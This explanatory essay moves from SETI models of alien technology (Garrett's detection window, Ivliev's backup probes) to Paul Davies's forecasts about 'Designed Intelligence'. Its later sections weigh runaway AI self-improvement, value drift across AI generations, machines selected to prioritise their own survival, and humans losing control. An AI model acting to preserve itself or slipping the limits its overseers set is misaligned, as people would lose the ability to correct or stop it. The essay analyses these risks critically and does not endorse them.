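Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, offers a more specific reason for silence. Our instruments can detect alien technology only between a lower level, where it is too weak, and an upper level, where it has become something we don't know how to look for. If technology grows exponentially, the time a civilisation spends between the two is

τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max / K_min)

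where α is the growth rate and K_max and K_min are the two levels. Garrett takes K_max to be a million times K_min. A million is about twenty doublings, so the window is simply twenty times the doubling time. He then replaces L in the Drake equation with this window. With optimistic values for the other factors, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy is about 0.01 × τ.

| Doubling time | Detection window | Detectable civilisations |
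|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 20 years | 0.2 |

The last row is Garrett's fast post-biological civilisation. The result depends very little on the assumed ratio of a million. A ratio of 10¹⁵ would take fifty doublings, which would make the window only two and a half times longer.

It depends much more on the assumption that progress makes a civilisation undetectable to us. Garrett acknowledges that growth may stall, that a society may restrict dangerous technologies and that an old beacon may keep running for millennia. An advanced AI might also build more powerful radio beacons instead of abandoning radio. And technology can't double every year for ten million years, so to find a very old civilisation we would need to be able to detect it after its growth had levelled off. Garrett recommends searching for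 waste heat and huge structures that could last for millions of years.

His model also doesn't explain why we have found no probes. A probe that reached the Moon while its makers still used radio would remain there after they stopped. The window is a good explanation of why we might miss their signals, but it doesn't fully answer Fermi's question.

### One exception would be enough

Ivliev argues that civilisations capable of spreading probably never arose close enough to reach us. In his view, a civilisation becomes capable of spreading once AI can run, repair and extend an industry in space without constant help from living beings, which he guesses is 50 to 200 years away for us. He thinks at least some civilisations past that point would quietly send out small probes as backups of their knowledge and perhaps their biology, without building galactic empires.

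He challenges the idea that machines would turn inward. A civilisation could do most of its computing at home and still send backups to other stars, so universal silence would require every civilisation to decide against sending them. In the example above, one civilisation every 100,000 years for four billion years makes 40,000. Even if each had only a one in 10,000 chance of sending out lasting probes, the chance that none of them did would be about 2%, assuming they decide independently. Universal silence would be less surprising if the physics of computing gave them all the same overwhelming reason to stay at home, but nobody has shown that such a reason exists.

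Ivliev's formal argument for sending backups is less convincing. He says backups make sense when pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe at home, V is the value of what would be lost and c is their cost. The condition leaves out the chance that a backup fails and the harm it might do, for instance by growing into a rival. He expects careful limits on copying to control that danger. Still, his case requires only that a few civilisations find the risk worth taking.

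Davies doesn't show that the obstacle lies just before his threshold, and he accepts that life or intelligence may be rare. Robin Hanson's work on the "Great Filter", which Davies discusses in his book, also leaves open where the obstacle lies. The filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops dead matter from turning into civilisations that spread across the stars. From their disagreement about the asteroid and Paris, Hanson concludes on Overcoming Bias that the step to high technology can be only a tiny part of the filter. If he is right, something else must explain the silence, such as a very low f_l or the early death of most civilisations.

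Hanson also criticises Davies for dismissing the possibility that rocks carry microbes between stars. If rocks can do this, a single lucky origin of life could have seeded many nearby planets, and the difficulty of starting life would be a weaker explanation for the absence of neighbours.

Searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits could test whether Ivliev's quiet probes exist. If they stay active or send replacements, some should be recent enough to find, which largely avoids the problem of a single ancient visit. A thorough search that found nothing would be evidence against such probes, but almost no evidence against a quantum computer between the galaxies that had never sent anything here.

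## What does Davies think AI on Earth will become, and is it dangerous?

Davies expects AI on Earth to develop much as he thinks it did in any ancient alien civilisation, with designed systems taking over their own improvement and far surpassing their makers. He set this out in 2015 in a short essay for Edge, a website that used to ask scientists and writers one big question a year. That year's question was what they thought about machines that think, and Davies replied that such machines would make most of the usual worries about AI irrelevant. Ten years later, in Physics World's *Quantum 2.0* (2025), a podcast about his book of the same name, he called the prospect "really scary" and still couldn't decide whether people should hand over to AI.

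### "Designed" instead of "artificial"

In the 2015 essay, Davies complains that the words "artificial" and "machine" make people think of metal robots and digital computers rather than living organisms. He prefers the term "Designed Intelligence" (DI) because he expects the difference between natural and artificial to disappear very soon. He finds it absurd to think that a "metallic contraption with wired innards" might have rights or disobey human laws.

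A thing's rights may depend on what it is made of, if that affects whether it can feel anything, but a program can do what its makers forbade whatever it runs on.

"Designed" is misleading too, because engineers choose the structure and training method of today's leading models, but the training sets their billions of internal numbers. In the same Edge collection, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan made the related point that people understand each step they program, but not how billions of steps add up to the machine's behaviour. Their essay is among the 32 in *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a selection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. Davies isn't included because MIRI chose essays by computer professionals.

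### Grown tissue or trained software?

Davies predicts that DI will increasingly rely on neural circuits that grow from genetically modified cells and assemble themselves into networks. As of late 2026 this hasn't happened, and the leading AI systems are trained software running on silicon chips.

Computing with living neurons does exist, on a small scale. In August 2024 Davies appeared in Sydney Opera House's *Your Brain on AI* with the neuroscientist Brett Kagan, whose team at Cortical Labs had taught about 800,000 neurons in a dish to play a crude version of the video game Pong. A human brain has about 100,000 times as many neurons as that dish. The company has since begun selling a computer built around living neurons.

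The essay gives no reason to expect neural tissue to prevail over digital computers. Engineers can copy, save and restart a trained model, while neurons are slow, need feeding and eventually die. The best argument for continuing to work with neurons is that they use very little energy.

Davies's forecast about who will design DI systems looks much better. He says people will be the first designers, but smarter DI systems will soon replace them and set off "a runaway process of complexification". AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, but people still choose the goals and decide which models to train.

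The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, in one of the essays that MIRI excerpts, breaks such a runaway process into four steps. A system must experiment on the world, discover simplifying structures that make hard reasoning manageable, design new algorithms and computing mechanisms, and then give these creations the autonomy and resources to do the same. Dietterich thinks only the last step is dangerous, and in 2015 he knew of no system that had taken it. AI systems now do a good deal of experimenting and designing, but their autonomy and resources come mostly from people.

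Other contributors doubted that runaway progress could last long. Neil Gershenfeld pointed out that exponential growth usually meets limits and levels off. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Google, added that some problems need more computing power than anyone will ever have, however intelligent they are. They are right that limits must exist, but they don't show that those limits are anywhere near human ability.

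Davies also predicts that DI systems will be "directly and comprehensively coupled", which would abolish separate selves. Human brains, by contrast, are only loosely connected, through speech and other signals. Today's AI is somewhere in between. Thousands of copies of a model can share exactly the same training, as no two people can, but when they work together they mostly send each other text, so they are closer to separate minds than to a single one. Software would be easier to connect closely than brains, so this forecast could still come true without any living tissue.

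### Three futures, with humans in charge of none

Davies then asks what will become of people. He says that only ethical barriers prevent us from augmenting human intelligence with the same technology. That underrates the technical barriers, since nobody knows which genetic changes would make a healthy brain much cleverer. He describes three possible futures:

- People refuse enhancement on ethical grounds and "agree to subordinate their hegemony to DI".
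- People modify their brains and bodies, then let DI manage any further enhancement. They become superhuman but remain inferior to DI.
- DI and augmented humans merge.

Humans don't stay in charge in any of these scenarios. A merged mind might carry some human wishes forward, but Davies doesn't say how much of it would be human. He also leaves out the possibility that people control DI or decide not to build it.

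In the futures Davies describes, people give way to DI only voluntarily. But he expects DI to replace its human designers "very soon", and people might have little to bargain with by the time they came to negotiate.

The software artist Scott Draves was more hopeful about living alongside machines. He noted that when evolution produced complex cells, many-celled bodies and brains, the older systems survived and the new ones worked with them. That gives some support to Davies's second future, but humans in that future might have as little control over its direction as a cell has over where its body goes.

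### Would the old questions go away?

Davies claims that DI will be so unlike individual human thinking, and the feelings that go with it, that "almost all the traditional questions" about AI's opportunities and dangers "will be transcended".

For some questions this is plausible. Edge had asked its contributors whether AIs would expect civil rights or have feelings. If DI has no separate selves, it makes little sense to ask whether each machine should have a vote. Someone might still ask whether the whole system could suffer, but people usually have individual machines in mind.

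DI could harm people whether or not it had a self. A system that controlled a dam could flood a town, for example, and the people downstream would want to know who could stop it. The stranger DI's thinking, the harder its behavior would be to predict, so Davies's description makes the question of what DI would do to us more urgent. People would have to answer that question early, while they were still the designers and could influence the first systems' goals.

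Davies comes close to the problem in his last sentence. He says that if we aren't alone, we should expect to communicate with a DI millions of years old, with "unimaginable intellectual power and incomprehensible agenda". Many AI safety researchers fear a similar system on Earth, one far more capable than people and with goals that people neither chose nor understand. Davies describes such an intelligence only among aliens, and doesn't discuss how anyone might control it.

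Several of the computer professionals did discuss control. Dietterich would limit the resources that an automated designer can give to its creations, which he considers easy because engineers routinely do this when testing new devices. The roboticist Josh Bongard thought the danger would depend on how much freedom people gave machines to pursue their goals. A machine told to remove broken widgets from a conveyor belt would be useful and dull. One told to "survive, reproduce, and improve" might leave us very little time to study it.

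Dietterich shows that engineers can set limits, but competitors may not all keep them. Another contributor, Joscha Bach, identified this weakness in the proposals. He expected generally intelligent machines to be cheap, so that every large company and government would have to use them or risk extinction. An organisation in that position has a strong reason to loosen the limits before its rivals do.

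Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, called fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded" and compared them to seeing a more efficient car engine and expecting warp drives. He was right that a program that labelled photographs in 2015 didn't understand them as a person would. That is harder to say of systems that now do scientific research. But even if Brooks was right about the danger, he was answering one of the old questions. Davies would need a different argument to show that the question no longer matters, and he doesn't offer one.

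### From cancer treatment to quantum AI

Davies's later statements begin with the benefits of AI. In ABC's *Paul Davies on the positive sides of artificial intelligence* (July 2024), he welcomes improvements in cancer diagnosis and treatment, and in brain functions such as memory. He had run several workshops a year on the nature and origin of cancer, with funding from the US National Cancer Institute. Better memory would be a modest form of the augmentation he described in 2015.

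Since then he has talked more about consciousness. On RNZ's *Will AI ever reach true consciousness?* (June 2025), he discussed whether AI could develop a sense of free will and said that scientists were still trying to work out what consciousness is. In the podcast that November, he said that most people would agree AI isn't conscious yet, but that we might "quite soon" reach the point where we may as well assume that it is.

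Davies's main interest now is quantum AI, which runs on or is combined with computers that exploit quantum effects. In one sense, all AI depends on quantum physics, which explains how microchips work. He calls that older technology Quantum 1.0. In Quantum 2.0, engineers store information in the states of individual particles.

In 2015, Davies said it was only just possible that DI would use quantum effects. In the University of Chicago Press's *Five Questions with Paul Davies*, he said that quantum AI "will soon be upon us". He was a little more cautious in the podcast, suggesting that some listeners might live to see a conscious version.

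An atom has no definite position until someone measures it, and Davies likes to picture its quantum state as a blend of alternative realities. Physicists describe this blend with a mathematical space that can have infinitely many dimensions. A measurement turns one of the alternatives into the reality we see. Davies argues that people therefore experience only a tiny part of what is there, but that a conscious quantum AI might explore all of it. In *From Quantum Spam to Quantum Minds*, a 2026 interview for Gizmodo, he told Lee that such an AI would be "a truly alien supermind" and would see all possible realities at once.

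Quantum computing doesn't show that this would happen. Even if a machine did experience the whole blend, it could report only a small part of it to us, because there is a limit to what anyone can read out of a quantum computer. Alternative realities are only one interpretation of quantum mechanics, and Davies himself counts a dozen or so rival proposals. He also has to assume that the machine is conscious.

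The science writer Brian Clegg, in a 2025 review of *Quantum 2.0*, thought Davies's enthusiasm hid the limits of quantum computers, which are hard to keep running, hard to get information in and out of, and suited only to certain kinds of problem. His example is climate modelling, which Davies suggests as a use without making those limits clear. Clegg would also have liked more about quantum AI. A blurb for the book, carried by FUTURES Podcast's *Quantum Intelligence w/ Paul Davies*, calls quantum AI "the most awesome and game-changing prospect of all".

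Davies also returns to the idea of merging with machines. Helmets with quantum sensors can already measure the brain's faint magnetic fields, and he told Lee that a better version "could literally read your thoughts". He imagines eventually coupling human brains to quantum computers, so that we could explore those other realities too. He finds this equally terrifying and intriguing and thinks it is a long way off. It would also require a way to send signals into the brain, whereas the helmet only reads them. In Techtonic's *Paul Davies, author, "Quantum 2.0"* (2026), broadcast on 31 August, mind-reading helmets and quantum AI were still "on the horizon".

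In 2015 Davies presented the end of separate selves as a route to higher thinking. He now asks whether a person connected to such a system would become "a mere node in something much bigger". He says the answer depends on one's philosophy, since some religions regard joining a cosmic consciousness as progress.

### Letting AI run the planet

The Physics World interviewer, Andrew Glester, asked why we shouldn't give power to something that might understand the world better than we do. "I keep changing my mind on this very topic," Davies replied. (He has reversed himself in public before. Davies (2008), in *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?*, told Edge that he had stopped believing in perfect, unchanging laws of physics, but he didn't discuss machine minds there.)

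Davies is tempted by the idea because elected leaders "seem to make a hash of things", and the people he most admires work outside politics. AI might manage climate change, hunger and supply chains while people enjoyed life.

Davies worries about later generations of AI. He supposes that people could give the first generation roughly human values, along the lines of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. But AI is already helping to develop its successors, and in evolution each generation makes mistakes in what it passes on. After a million generations, he thinks it "very, very unlikely" that the machines in charge would still have those values.

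If each new generation has a probability e of losing the values for good, the chance that they survive n generations is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in 1,000, the chance falls to a half after about 700 generations. For the chance to still be a half after a million generations, e would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

Errors don't have to build up like this. Computers can copy a file perfectly and check it against the original, and engineers could compare each generation's values with the first generation's instead of the previous one's. But the makers of a new AI have to train it and instil the values again, not just copy them, and the new system may be cleverer than whoever checks the result. Davies's argument therefore works best if people leave the checking to the machines, as he imagines they will.

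The values that replaced ours might not be random either. If many designs competed, those best at getting themselves copied would become more common. Physics World introduces the episode by asking about machines that "may well prioritize their own survival". Davies doesn't put it that way in the interview, but this kind of competition could produce such machines.

The computer designer Daniel Hillis described a similar problem in 2015. In the passage that MIRI quotes, he compares thinking machines to governments and corporations, which people designed to serve the common good but which developed goals of their own. His examples suggest that the trouble could start long before the millionth generation. Dirk Helbing, by contrast, thought it might be better to let machines evolve their own, superior ethics, because they would probably learn to cooperate. But machines could cooperate well with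 one another and still neglect us.

Davies also understates how hard it is to give even the first generation of AIs human values. Nobody has a reliable way to do it, and many of Asimov's stories are about his laws of robotics going wrong.

Even so, Davies's view has changed a lot since 2015, when he treated the handover as something people might calmly agree to and said the familiar dangers would be transcended. He now takes one of those dangers seriously and explains why. He still doubts that humans will stay in control. He said that the process "may be unstoppable" once it starts.

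Davies came closest to proposing a policy when he told Glester that we ought to have an ethical and practical framework for AI, and mentioned not putting it in charge of a battlefield. There is no sign that he has endorsed any particular law, treaty or pause in development, and Arizona State University's *Media appearances*, a list of his broadcasts and articles, includes nothing about regulating AI.

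His own argument does suggest that policy might start with the money, chips and permission that each new generation of AI still needs from people. People can still refuse to provide these, but refusing would be much harder once AI systems could approve and pay for their own successors.
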